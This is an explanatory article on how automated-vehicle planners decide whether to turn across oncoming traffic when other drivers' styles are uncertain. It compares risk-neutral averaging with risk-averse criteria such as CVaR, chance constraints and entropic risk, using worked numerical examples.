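# Risk-averse and risk-neutral driving decisions when other drivers' behaviour is uncertain

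## The problem of crossing traffic without knowing how others will drive

An automated vehicle, which is driven by software, often shares the road with people whose next move cannot be predicted with certainty. This is most difficult where two paths cross, because the vehicle must go or wait, and whether going is safe depends partly on what another driver is about to do. Researchers distinguish risk-neutral methods, which choose the action with the best average outcome, from risk-averse methods, which give extra weight to bad outcomes. Either kind of method can produce a car that drives too rashly or hardly moves.

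The clearest case is a turn across oncoming traffic. In a country that drives on the right, an automated vehicle is waiting to turn left at a junction without a green arrow. A car with right of way approaches, and its driver may or may not slow down to let the vehicle through. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) describes how Rahmati and colleagues reduced this encounter to two options for each vehicle: the turning one turns or waits, and the oncoming one keeps driving or decelerates.

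A driver crossing traffic has little time to find out how the other drivers will behave. In *Addressing Inherent Uncertainty*, Bernhard, Pollok and Knoll (2019) simulated a junction of this kind in which the other cars start at 29 to 36 km/h, with gaps of roughly 7, 16 or 20 metres between them. At 36 km/h, even the widest gap passes in about two seconds.

This situation is common. Intersections account for 40% of driving accidents, according to *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections* (Bouton, Cosgun and Kochenderfer, 2017). Driverless cars now go through them daily, and the robotaxi company Waymo had reached 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

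### What the planner does

The planner is the software that chooses the vehicle's next manoeuvre. It is usually one stage in a sequence, which *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) lists as perception, prediction, planning and control.

1. **Observe.** Sensors measure where the approaching car is and how fast it is moving.
2. **Predict.** The software works out where that car could be over the next few seconds. Usually there are several possible futures, each with a probability.
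3. **Score.** The planner takes a set of candidate actions and works out how each would turn out in the predicted futures. Bernhard and colleagues allow only four: brake at 3 m/s², hold speed, or accelerate at 2 or 5 m/s².
4. **Act.** The vehicle carries out the first step of the best candidate, and the software starts again from new measurements.

Designs differ mostly in the third step. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) generate many random sequences of control inputs, sample several ways the surrounding traffic might respond to each, and add up the costs. The self-driving company Aurora uses a Proposer-Ranker architecture, described in its *AI Alignment*, in which one part proposes a broad set of possible behaviours before the system chooses one.

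Bernhard and colleagues repeat the loop every 0.2 seconds. Naghshvar, Sadek and Wiggers (2018), in *Risk-averse Behavior Planning for Autonomous Driving under Uncertainty*, use two planners. The behaviour planner picks a manoeuvre twice a second, looking 7.5 seconds ahead. The motion planner turns that manoeuvre into a path twenty times a second and may brake harder than the manoeuvre requires.

Commercial systems do not always keep the steps separate. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one large model fuses camera, lidar and radar data, predicts what other road users will do and generates the vehicle's own trajectories, which a separate layer then verifies. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that some competitors increasingly rely on a single "end-to-end" system. Such a system must still decide whether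 to go or wait, but an outsider will find it harder to tell which prediction led to the decision.

Waiting and going are not equivalent options, because the vehicle makes the decision repeatedly. If it waits, it can decide again a fraction of a second later, with a little more evidence about the other car. Once it starts to go, it can reverse that decision only until its front end enters the other car's lane.

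### What the planner cannot see

Sensors can measure the approaching car's position and speed, but not whether its driver is inclined to yield. Naghshvar and colleagues list human intentions among the things that "cannot be physically sensed". Sunberg and Kochenderfer make the same point about aggressiveness in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (2020), since software can only infer it from how the car moves.

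A common approach is to assume that every driver has a driving style, a lasting tendency that the planner cannot observe directly. The idea comes from game theory, where such a tendency is called a "type". Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, treat a type as a black-box program that takes in the history so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. The designer guesses a short list of these programs, and the planner compares each program's predictions with what the other driver does.

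Bernhard and colleagues model two driving styles. A "passive" driver reacts to the turning vehicle, while an "aggressive" one does not brake even when the vehicle is already in the lane. Before each simulated run, the software picks one style at random, with equal chances in the mixed setting, and assigns it to all the other cars for the whole run. The planner is not told which style was picked.

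This picture contains three separate unknowns: which style this driver has, how common each style is among drivers generally, and whether the list of styles describes real people at all. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how they interact:

P(style | observed motion) ∝ P(style) × P(observed motion | style)

The left-hand side is the planner's belief about this driver. The first term on the right is how common the style is, and the second comes from the model of that style. In an invented example, half of all drivers yield, and at a certain distance from the junction yielding drivers ease off the accelerator three times as often as the others. If the approaching car eases off, the probability that its driver will yield rises from 50% to 75%. Where only one driver in five yields, the same evidence raises it from 20% to about 43%, and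 going is probably still a bad idea. If everyone eases off at that spot because of a bump in the road, easing off doesn't indicate whether a driver will yield, but a planner with the wrong model will still raise its estimate.

### Chance and ignorance

Statisticians usually distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance and which no further information removes, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and which information can reduce. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) give the example of someone who knows no Swahili and may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails. That person could look the word up in a dictionary, but has no comparable way to find out how the coin will land.

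Bernhard and colleagues call uncertainty about the approaching driver's style "inherent or aleatoric", while Sunberg and Kochenderfer class it as epistemic. Each label fits the planner it came with. Bernhard and colleagues' software learns from many runs, each with a freshly drawn style, and chooses its action from the current positions and speeds. More training cannot reveal which style the next run will bring. Sunberg and Kochenderfer's planner keeps a belief about each driver and revises it as the cars move, so watching does reduce the uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman expect this kind of disagreement because they treat the two kinds of uncertainty as relative to a model, so changing the model can turn one into the other.

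The source of a planner's uncertainty matters at a junction because the vehicle can usually wait a moment longer before deciding. There is a much stronger reason to wait if another half-second would resolve the uncertainty than if it would remain just as large. If the planner had to make a final decision immediately, the source might make no difference, since a 50% probability would count the same whatever caused the uncertainty.

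Uncertainty about how common each driving style is comes more clearly from a lack of knowledge, because observing more drivers reduces it. Many planning studies assume this uncertainty doesn't exist. Bernhard and colleagues take the mix of styles as known, and their planner learns it by training on the same mix used in the test. However, a vehicle that moves from one city to another may encounter a different mix.

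The third unknown, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman call model uncertainty, is the most troublesome. They consider it very difficult to capture, let alone quantify. Observing the approaching car for longer does not necessarily help, because if every driving style on the list is wrong, the belief may settle on whichever fits least badly. Albrecht and colleagues propose a running statistical test of whether the other party's behaviour is consistent with the assumed type. In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead train several networks to estimate how an action will turn out. They treat disagreement among the networks as epistemic uncertainty and the spread within each network's own estimate as aleatoric uncertainty. Disagreement is a useful warning, but its absence is less reassuring when all the networks learned from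 the same simulated drivers.

Some uncertainty would remain even if all three questions were answered. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) notes that people with a fixed goal still vary in how they carry out a movement, so a driver who means to yield may brake early or late.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) doubt that the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are enough. They find that researchers use the same terms for mathematically different quantities, and they recommend starting from the decision and the consequences of a mistake. That seems right for the junction, where uncertainty about the other driver matters to the extent that it affects whether to go or wait. Uncertainty about whether a driver will brake gently or firmly may not affect that decision at all.

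### Return and attitude to risk

A planner needs a common scale to compare going with waiting. It can use the return, which is the total reward of a manoeuvre after penalties for delay and collision are subtracted from the reward for arriving. Bernhard and colleagues give 100 points for completing the turn and subtract 1,000 for a collision and 5 for every 0.2-second step. They also discount the future, so that each step counts for 5% less than the one before. The penalties for delay can therefore never total more than 100 points, a tenth of the penalty for an immediate collision. The designers chose these figures, and different ones would make the car more or less cautious.

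Since the other driver's behaviour is uncertain, each action has a distribution of possible returns. Going has a good return if the other driver slows down and a terrible one if the cars collide. Waiting has a narrower spread of returns, with a small penalty in most cases.

A risk-neutral planner averages the possible returns of each action, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the action with the highest average. The 1,000 points lost in a crash count towards this average, but even a large loss has little effect on it if the probability is small enough. Li and colleagues warn that an action with a high average may therefore still carry a non-negligible chance of an unsafe outcome. A risk-averse planner ranks actions by a criterion that gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. Several such criteria exist, including one that averages only the worst outcomes,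 and they can favour different actions at the same junction.

Risk aversion changes how the planner ranks actions, but not its beliefs about the other driver. If the model of driving styles omits the kind of driver who is approaching, a risk-averse planner will give extra weight to the wrong bad outcomes.

### The two errors and how researchers count them

The planner can go when it should have waited, or wait when it should have gone.

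| | The other driver slows down | The other driver keeps speed |
|---|---|---|
| **The vehicle goes** | It crosses promptly | Collision, or hard braking to avoid one |
| **The vehicle waits** | Needless delay, perhaps with both cars stopped | The wait was right |

A single crossing does not show whether the decision was sound, because a vehicle can pull out at too great a risk and still cross safely. Researchers therefore measure outcomes over many crossings. The usual measure of the first error is the collision rate, the share of runs that end in a crash. For the second, Bernhard and colleagues use the time-out rate, which is the share of runs that exceed a 14-second limit, and the average crossing time.

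Each measure has a limitation. Bernhard and colleagues average crossing time over successful runs only, so a planner that either crosses quickly or not at all can appear fast unless the time-out rate is also reported. Collision counts depend on how the other drivers are simulated. Sunberg and Kochenderfer simulate drivers who always stop or slow in time to avoid a collision, so they instead mark a situation as unsafe whenever any vehicle has to brake hard.

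Collision counts also depend on which collisions are blamed on the automated vehicle. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark for planners, penalises only collisions for which the automated vehicle could be responsible, such as running into a stopped car or one in front. These do not include being hit from behind, so a vehicle that hesitates and is struck by the car behind it would escape the penalty. The benchmark also measures progress against the distance an expert driver covered along the route. A later version, *nuPlan-R* (2025), has a success rate that counts extremely low progress as a major failure, alongside severe collisions. That is sensible for a pass mark, but the success rate does not distinguish a crash from a standstill.

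It is usually easy to improve safety by sacrificing efficiency, or efficiency by sacrificing safety. For example, a vehicle that never starts its turn cannot hit anyone while turning. Sunberg and Kochenderfer therefore vary the weight on safety relative to efficiency and plot the results as a curve. One planner is then better than another if, over most of the range, it is safer for the same efficiency or more efficient for the same safety.

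Each kind of evidence on how planners perform has gaps that another kind can partly fill. Theory and planning models show what follows from stated assumptions about drivers. Simulation can repeat a crossing thousands of times, but Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) points out that replayed traffic does not react to the vehicle, and argues that even simulated traffic that reacts cannot replace driverless miles on real roads. Waymo has an interest in saying so, having driven more of those miles than most, but the point about replay holds regardless. Studies of people record how drivers and passengers respond to a cautious or assertive vehicle. Crash records count real harm but largely miss needless waiting. Incident reports include some of that waiting but do not show how often it happens.

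## How averaging over driving styles leads to rash or timid choices

A risk-neutral planner that cannot tell which driving style it faces averages over all the styles on its list to get one score for going and one for waiting. Which score is higher depends on how common each style is and on how many points the designers take off for a delay or a crash.

### A worked example

In this example, a vehicle turns left across oncoming traffic with the rewards used by Bernhard and colleagues, which are 100 points for arriving, −1,000 for a collision and −5 for each step of 0.2 seconds. For simplicity, the example leaves out their discount on future rewards and the time the crossing itself takes, which reduces the total reward by about the same amount whether the vehicle goes now or later.

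The other figures in this example are invented. Half of all drivers are aggressive. If the vehicle goes now, it collides with an aggressive driver 8% of the time and never with a passive one. If it waits two seconds, it can cross safely, but it loses 50 points because the wait takes ten steps.

- Going in front of a passive driver returns 100.
- Going in front of an aggressive driver returns 0.92 × 100 − 0.08 × 1,000 = 12 on average.
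- Going in front of an unknown driver therefore returns 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 12 = 56.
- Waiting returns 100 − 50 = 50.

The risk-neutral planner goes, because 56 is more than 50. If it knew that the other driver was aggressive, it would wait, because 12 is less than 50. The high return with passive drivers makes up for the low return with aggressive ones. A planner that could tell the two apart would go when the driver was passive and wait when the driver was aggressive, averaging 75 points with no collisions. The planner that can't tell them apart crashes once in every 25 crossings.

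The same arithmetic gives a general rule. If p is the overall probability of a collision, going returns 100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p, or 100 − 1,100p. This is more than 50 as long as p is below 50/1,100, which is about 4.5%. For any set of rewards of this kind, the planner goes when

p < cost of waiting / (reward for arriving + collision penalty)

In the example, p is 0.08 times the share of aggressive drivers, so the planner goes as long as fewer than about 57% of drivers are aggressive.

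### The price of time in collisions

Arriving scores 1,100 points more than crashing, and each second of waiting subtracts 25 points. The planner therefore treats one collision as equivalent to 44 seconds of delay. Bernhard and colleagues never state this figure, but it follows from their three rewards. Every planner that adds up penalties for delay and collision implicitly sets such a trade-off.

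In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) asked researchers how they had arrived at their reward functions. All eight teams that described the process had adjusted the weights by trial and error until the software drove acceptably. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that designers set the basic collision penalty by hand, and that the safety standards ISO 26262 and SOTIF do not define safety in a way that helps them. It adds that a reward function that penalises only collisions gives a near miss the same score as a comfortable crossing.

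Knox and colleagues examined nine reward functions published from 2017 to 2020. Seven gave a higher return to a drive that crashes halfway than to a car that stays parked. The researchers also calculated how often a car could crash before parking it became the better choice. Even under the strictest function, driving still scored higher than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Only one of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety doesn't matter.

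Bernhard and colleagues' rewards do better on the simplest version of this test. A planner that stands still until the 14-second limit loses 350 points, much less than it would lose in a crash. However, if its only alternative were waiting until time ran out, a planner that needed five seconds to cross would still start crossing with an almost 30% chance of collision.

Governments also trade time against safety, but they publish the values they use. The US Department of Transportation says safety rules sometimes slow travel, which is one reason it needs a value for delay. Its value of a statistical life for 2024 is $13.7 million, which is the benefit it assigns to small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. A table by Caltrans, California's transport department, gives the federal value of personal travel time as $21.80 an hour in 2024 dollars. At these values, preventing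 one expected death is worth as much as avoiding about 630,000 hours, or 72 years, of delay.

Most collisions kill nobody, but suppose that one in a thousand did and the rest caused no harm. An average collision would then be as bad as delaying one person by about 630 hours, not 44 seconds. At 25 points a second, the penalty would have to be about 57 million points, and the planner would accept a collision risk of only about one in a million to save two seconds.

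This comparison is harsh on rewards meant for simulated experiments. Low penalties can also help during training. With high penalties, a learning program that still drives badly may score best by not moving, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a better driver or raise the penalty gradually as the program learns. Neither approach requires the finished planner to keep a low penalty.

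Discounting also affects how much collision risk the car accepts. At the 5% per step that Bernhard and colleagues use, 100 points that arrive ten steps later count for only about 60. If the crossing itself took no time, this would lower the return from waiting to about 20 and raise the acceptable collision probability from 4.5% to 7.3%. A designer who adds a discount to help the software learn therefore also makes the car accept more risk. *Risk-Constrained Interactive Planning for Balancing Safety and Efficiency of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bernhard, 2022) lists discounting among the factors that shift the balance between safety and efficiency unpredictably.

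### Timid choices and wrong estimates

The same planner becomes timid if the collision penalty is 10,000 and only one driver in ten is aggressive. The overall probability of a collision is then 0.8%, so going returns 0.992 × 100 − 0.008 × 10,000, or about 19 points, while waiting still returns 50. The planner therefore waits, although nine out of ten drivers would have yielded.

That choice may be reasonable, since one collision in 125 crossings would be an appalling record and most people would give up two seconds to avoid it. But the planner loses points by treating every driver alike. If it recognised the passive drivers, it would average 95 points instead of 50, with no more collisions. Because not knowing the driver's style loses 45 points per crossing here, compared with 19 in the first example, it can be worthwhile to watch the other car before committing.

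So far, the planner has used the true share of aggressive drivers. If its estimate is wrong, its choices can be too rash or too timid. The following cases show both errors, each with the 8% collision probability used earlier.

| Collision penalty | Assumed share of aggressive drivers | True share | Choice | True average return from going | Points lost per crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 70% | Goes | 38 | 12 |
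| 1,000 | 70% | 50% | Waits | 56 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 10% | Goes | 19 | 31 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 5% | Waits | 60 | 10 |

The first row could describe a planner that was trained in a calm city and then moved to a more aggressive one. It keeps choosing to go, and its collision rate rises from 4% to 5.6%. The second row could describe the opposite move, after which the vehicle waits unnecessarily.

A larger penalty does not solve this problem. With a penalty of 10,000, the planner switches from going to waiting when about 6% of drivers are aggressive, so an error of a few percentage points can reverse the decision. The planner multiplies the share of aggressive drivers by the 8% risk from an aggressive driver, so halving either estimate has the same effect.

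### Where the average enters the formal models

Researchers usually describe a sequence of driving decisions as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (where the cars are and how fast they are moving), a set of actions, the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The value of an action is

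Q(s, a) = average over next states s′ of [reward + γ × the best Q(s′, a′)]

where s is the current state, a is the action and γ is the discount factor (1 if there is no discount). The average appears at every step, since the value of the next state is itself an average over what may follow. By the time the planner compares two actions, each is a single number.

This model assumes that the planner can see the whole state, but driving style is hidden. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, therefore replaces the state with a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. Naghshvar and colleagues call the exact solution of their planning problem computationally intractable and use a shortcut known as QMDP. The planner works out the value of an action in each possible state as if it knew that state, and then averages these values using the belief as weights:

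Q(belief, a) = sum over states s of [P(s) × Q(s, a)]

The calculation 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 12 in the example above has exactly this form.

A third model, the stochastic Bayesian game, treats the other drivers as players with hidden types. *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) introduced it for software that must work with unfamiliar agents. The software keeps a probability for each type on a list supplied by its designer. It averages the payoff of each action over the types and over what each type might do, then picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Bernhard and colleagues use this model for their junction, with driving styles as the types.

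Averaging over types can work well even if the list of types is wrong. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested their method in a simulated game in which players collect food together. The method was more than twice as efficient as the alternatives, although none of the types on its list exactly matched the other players. But a wasted move in that game reduced the score by 0.01 points, and a run could last 1,000 steps. Their guarantee of optimal play also relies on the software eventually identifying the other players' types. A vehicle at a junction has a few seconds to judge how other drivers will behave, and its first mistake may cause a crash.

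Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also describe how the belief itself can go wrong. The usual update multiplies the probabilities that a type assigns to each of the other player's past actions. If any of those probabilities is zero, the software rules that type out for good. Suppose a designer assumes that aggressive drivers never ease off before a junction. If an aggressive driver briefly lifts off the accelerator, the software becomes certain that the driver is passive, and the estimated return from going jumps from 56 to 100. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy propose adding the probabilities instead, with more weight on recent actions, so that a type that was ruled out can be considered again.

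### How an average hides a rare disaster

In the first example, 96 out of 100 crossings return 100 points and four return −1,000, for an average of 56. A risk-neutral planner would be indifferent between this crossing and a manoeuvre that returned exactly 56 every time.

Bernhard and colleagues give an example of this from a single simulated right turn. After 1.2 seconds, the possible returns from the strongest acceleration included a long tail of unlikely but very bad outcomes. The likely gains outweighed that tail, so the risk-neutral planner chose the strongest acceleration and crashed. A version that based its choice only on the worse outcomes accelerated more gently and completed the turn. The researchers picked this run to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often the error occurs.

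Naghshvar and colleagues found something similar on a highway. Their vehicle could see 60 metres ahead, and its planner assumed a 10% chance that a stationary object stood at the edge of that range. Choosing the action with the best average outcome led to a speed of about 83 km/h, at which the car needed 76 metres to stop safely with moderate braking. Full braking would have stopped it in a little over 40 metres, so the plan depended on an emergency stop if the object was there. Planning for only one of the two cases was not a good alternative. A planner that assumed a clear road drove at the full desired speed of 105 km/h, and one that assumed an obstacle settled at a much lower speed.

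Rare events are also a problem because many planners estimate the average from a limited number of simulated futures. Bernhard argues that collision probability is only useful as a safety measure if the planner can estimate it down to about one fatal event per million hours of driving, which would take an unrealistic number of samples. Even a much more common event is easy to miss. If an action leads to a collision once in 10,000 times and the planner simulates 1,000 futures, none of them will contain a collision in about nine cases out of ten. The collision penalty then has no effect, however large it is, and the planner can be rash. In the remaining cases, usually one future will contain a collision, so the planner will overestimate the risk tenfold and can be timid.

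### The case for risk neutrality

Averaging may still be the right rule. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, explains that designers normally aim to follow expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. A chooser gives each outcome a utility, which measures how good or bad it is, and picks the action with the highest average utility. Someone who prefers £100 for certain to a 50% chance of £300 can still follow the theory, if the first £100 is worth more to them than the next £200. On this view, aversion to crashes should be included in the utility given to a crash, so a planner that takes too many risks has too low a collision penalty. Whether a higher penalty can do everything a risk criterion does is a separate question.

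The argument is stronger for whoever designs a whole fleet. Thoma imagines an automated car approaching a person who is stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Many people would stay in lane to rule out two deaths. But over 100,000 independent situations like this, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. The chance that changing lanes would kill more than 250 is about 0.7%. The choice that looks cautious in a single case would therefore almost certainly kill more people in total.

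Over a million crossings, the first planner's decision to go would cause 40,000 collisions and save two million seconds of waiting, or about 23 days. No operator would want that, but the planner is correctly applying a rule that treats a collision as being as bad as 44 seconds of waiting. With a penalty anywhere near the 57 million points calculated above, the same risk-neutral planner would wait. If the operator has already set the right penalty, adding risk aversion would increase safety but cause more delay than the operator thought the extra safety justified.

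Thoma accepts that the argument is not decisive for everyone, because a passenger takes one trip at a time and may reasonably care more about avoiding the worst outcome than about the fleet's average. Thoma thinks designers have to choose between the passenger's point of view and the fleet's, and that either choice has drawbacks. The fleet's point of view seems more natural for a robotaxi company, which makes the same decision in thousands of cars, than for a private owner, who might want to adjust how the car drives.

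A more serious limit is that Thoma's calculation assumes known probabilities and independent cases. Luck evens out over many trips, but that doesn't correct an error shared by every car. If the whole fleet uses an estimate that half of drivers are aggressive when the true share is 70%, it will have about 56,000 collisions per million crossings instead of the predicted 40,000, however many trips it makes.

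## What each risk criterion does to the same decision

In the junction example, going returns 100 points in 96% of crossings and −1,000 in the other 4%, while waiting always returns 50. Going returns 56 on average, so a risk-neutral planner goes. A risk-averse planner uses the same figures but applies a different criterion to score the option of going, and it waits if that score is below 50.

### The criteria and their formulas

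One way to penalise risk is to subtract a multiple of the standard deviation, which measures how far returns typically lie from their average:

score = average − k × standard deviation

The score for going has a standard deviation of about 216 points, because a crash scores so much less than a safe crossing. With k = 0.1, going is worth 34 and the planner waits, as it would for any k above about 0.03.

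A chance constraint limits the collision probability instead:

go only if P(collision) ≤ δ

A chance constraint with a 1% limit forbids going, and one with a 5% limit allows it. The constraint doesn't rank the actions that pass, so the planner needs a second rule to choose among them. If that rule is to maximise average return, the planner with the 5% limit goes. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, consider chance constraints suitable for events that either happen or don't, but not for outcomes of varying severity. The constraint treats a 4% chance of a scrape the same as a 4% chance of a fatal crash.

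Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For a return R, it is

CVaR = maximum over v of [v − (average of max(v − R, 0)) / α]

The best v is the value at risk, the highest return within the worst fraction α of outcomes. Bernhard and colleagues used α = 0.7. The worst 70 of every 100 crossings are then the four collisions and 66 of the safe crossings, so going is worth (4 × −1,000 + 66 × 100) / 70, or about 37.

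Bernhard and colleagues also tested a criterion that Shaun Wang devised for pricing insurance. It changes the probabilities before taking the average:

F′(r) = Φ[Φ⁻¹(F(r)) + β]

Here F(r) is the probability of a return of r or less, and Φ is the same function for a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A β of 0.2 raises the collision probability from 4% to about 6%, so going is worth about 33.

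Bernhard and colleagues probably printed this formula with the wrong sign. They set β to −0.2, which in the printed formula would lower the collision probability and make going worth 72. They also write that β moves the average of a normal distribution from μ to μ + βσ, where σ is the standard deviation, but the printed formula moves it to μ − βσ. A negative β is cautious under their description, which matches their finding that the vehicle became conservative when β fell below −0.4.

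Entropic risk, which is popular in control theory, uses an exponential to magnify bad outcomes:

score = −(1/θ) × ln(average of e^(−θR))

With θ = 0.001, going is worth 23. A θ close to zero gives the plain average, and a very large θ gives the worst case. The worst-case criterion scores each action by its lowest possible return, so going is worth −1,000 however unlikely a collision is.

| Criterion | Setting | Score for going | Choice | Highest collision probability at which it goes |
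|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | none | 56 | Goes | 4.5% |
| Average minus standard deviation | k = 0.1 | 34 | Waits | 2.9% |
| Chance constraint, then average | δ = 1% | Forbidden | Waits | 1% |
| Chance constraint, then average | δ = 5% | 56 | Goes | 4.5% |
| CVaR | α = 0.7 | 37 | Waits | 3.2% |
| Wang | β = 0.2 | 33 | Waits | 2.9% |
| Entropic risk | θ = 0.001 | 23 | Waits | 2.6% |
| Worst case | none | −1,000 | Waits | 0% |

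With only two possible outcomes, every criterion amounts to a limit on the collision probability. A designer could get almost any of these limits from almost any criterion by changing its setting, so for this decision the choice of setting matters more than the choice of criterion.

Settings are hard to compare between papers because authors define α in opposite ways. Bernhard and colleagues use α for the fraction of outcomes that enter the average, so a smaller α is more cautious. Lamarre and Kelly (2025) follow the same convention in *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs*. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DRCC-LPVMPC*, write CVaR with the subscript 1 − ε, where ε is that fraction, so a larger subscript is more cautious. "CVaR at 0.95" could therefore mean the average over the worst 95% of outcomes, which gives going a value of 54, or over the worst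 5%, which gives it a value of −780.

### When CVaR is just a larger crash penalty

If p is the collision probability and is no greater than α, CVaR scores going at

100 − 1,100 × p / α

This is the risk-neutral formula with p divided by α. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, derive the same division for any cost with two possible values. At α = 0.7, the highest acceptable collision probability falls from 4.5% to 0.7 × 4.5%, or 3.2%.

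A risk-neutral planner with a collision penalty of about −1,471 would give going the same score as CVaR does. It would also make the same choice at this junction for any collision probability and any length of wait. In this simple case, changing the penalty therefore has the same effect as using CVaR.

CVaR also can't make up for a penalty that is far too low. Under the assumptions used earlier, official values of time and safety implied a penalty of about 57 million points. To be equally cautious with a penalty of 1,000, a CVaR planner would need an α of about 0.00002. Even α = 0.05, which sounds strict, is equivalent to a penalty of only 21,900.

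For entropic risk, the equivalence holds for any number of outcomes. Ranking actions by entropic risk is the same as ranking them by the average of −e^(−θR), so a designer can replace the criterion by giving each total return a new score. This fits the argument from expected utility theory that aversion to crashes belongs in the utilities. Majumdar and Pavone, however, warn that adjusting costs to obtain caution can turn into "cost function hacking" and lead a robot to behave irrationally.

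The equivalence between CVaR and a larger penalty weakens when crashes differ in severity. Suppose the vehicle can cross slowly, with a 10% chance of a scrape worth −200, or quickly, with a 2% chance of a crash worth −1,000. Either crossing is worth 100 if nothing goes wrong.

| | Slow crossing | Quick crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 70 | 78 |
| CVaR, α = 0.7 | 57 | 69 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | −200 | −340 |

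At α = 0.05, CVaR favours the slow crossing. Dividing both accident probabilities by the same number would never make the slow crossing preferable, because the quick crossing has the smaller average loss. Raising only the crash penalty to more than 1,400 would, but no fixed penalties match CVaR in general. If the chance of a scrape doubled to 20%, the slow crossing would still score −200 at α = 0.05, since scrapes already make up all of the worst 5% of outcomes. A risk-neutral planner would give it a lower score because of the extra scrapes.

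A small α can be a serious weakness when every option is dangerous. At α = 0.05, a crossing with a 5% chance of a crash and one with a 50% chance both score −1,000. A planner choosing between two such actions, perhaps after another driver's mistake, would have no reason to prefer the safer one.

### CVaR as doubt about the probabilities

CVaR has a second interpretation. Suppose the planner doesn't quite trust its probabilities, and allows that the true probability of any outcome could be up to 1/α times its estimate. CVaR is the lowest average return within those limits:

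CVaR = minimum over q of Σ qᵢRᵢ, where each qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/α and the qᵢ add up to 1

Here pᵢ is the estimated probability of outcome i and Rᵢ is its return. At α = 0.7, the true collision probability could be 5.7% rather than the estimated 4%, which again gives an average of 37. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) likewise describes CVaR as the expected cost under the worst modelling errors that a given "error budget" allows.

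This gives the designer a more practical way to choose α. If they think the collision estimate could be too low by a factor of two, they can set α to 0.5. But this doesn't protect against a kind of driver who is missing from the model, because that driver has zero probability, and dividing zero by α still gives zero.

Shapiro and Li prove that adding a sufficiently extreme outcome can change CVaR by any amount, however small the outcome's probability. For instance, adding a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 57 million points would lower CVaR at α = 0.7 by about 81,000 points. The plain average has the same property, but the value at risk hardly changes if the added probability is small. Shapiro and Li note that some authors see this sensitivity as an advantage, because a risk measure should respond to possible large losses. That argument seems right for driving decisions, where the large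 losses are crashes.

Chance constraints can also allow for doubt about the probabilities themselves. Fang and colleagues require their constraint to hold for every probability distribution close to the one in their data, though their data concern errors in predicting the vehicle's own motion, not other drivers'. At the junction, a 5% limit on collision probability lets the vehicle go if exactly half of drivers are aggressive. If the limit must hold for any share up to 70%, the collision probability could be as high as 5.6%, so the vehicle has to wait.

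### Applying CVaR to outcomes or to driving styles

So far, CVaR has been applied to final outcomes, either a safe crossing or a collision. A planner can also apply it to driving styles, as Zhang, Pantazis and colleagues (2024) do in *An Efficient Risk-aware Branch MPC for Automated Driving* with another driver's "Yield" and "Assert" modes. The planner first calculates the average return from going in front of each kind of driver, which is 100 for a passive driver and 12 for an aggressive one. It then averages these returns over the worst fraction α of drivers.

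At α = 0.7, the worst 70% of drivers are the 50% who are aggressive and another 20% who are passive. Going is worth (50 × 12 + 20 × 100) / 70, or 37, the same as before. The two methods agree for any α down to 0.5. At α = 0.05, the worst 5% of drivers are all aggressive, so going is worth 12, while applying the same α to outcomes gives −780.

Both scores are below 50, so both planners wait two seconds. If they had to wait four seconds, waiting would be worth 0. The planner that applies CVaR to styles would then go, while the one that applies it to outcomes would still wait. Applying CVaR to styles makes a planner cautious about which driver it has met but leaves it risk-neutral about what that driver will do, so however small α becomes, it still averages the 8% risk of colliding with an aggressive driver with the other outcomes.

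A planner can also be uncertain about how common each style is. Suppose it assigns equal probability to the share of aggressive drivers being 30% or 70%. The overall collision probability is still 4%, so a risk-neutral planner goes, as it would if the share were known to be 50%. But going is worth 74 on average if the share is 30% and only 38 if it is 70%. CVaR at α = 0.7 over these two averages is 48, so a planner using this criterion waits. If the share were known to be 50%, the same calculation would give 56 and the planner would go.

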